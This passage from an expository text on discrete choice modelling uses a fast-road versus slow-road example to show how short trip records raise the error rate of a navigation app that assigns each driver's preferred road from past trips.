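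It does more harm in a forecast. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 13% of drivers between indifference and a one-unit preference for the fast road. If drivers always take the road they value more, the analyst would expect a one-unit toll on the fast road to make all of them switch, but nobody would.

Short records also make it hard to assign each person to a type. Suppose 80% of drivers prefer the fast road and take it on 60% of trips, while the other 20% prefer the slow road and take the fast one on only 40%. A navigation app that recommends the fast road to everyone is wrong for 20% of drivers. If it instead recommends the road each driver used more often on her last five trips, it is wrong for 32%. If it also accounts for the 80/20 split between types, it is wrong for 19%, barely better than recommending the fast road to everyone. With 51 trips per driver, recommending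 the road each driver used more often is wrong for only about 7%, even without accounting for the split.
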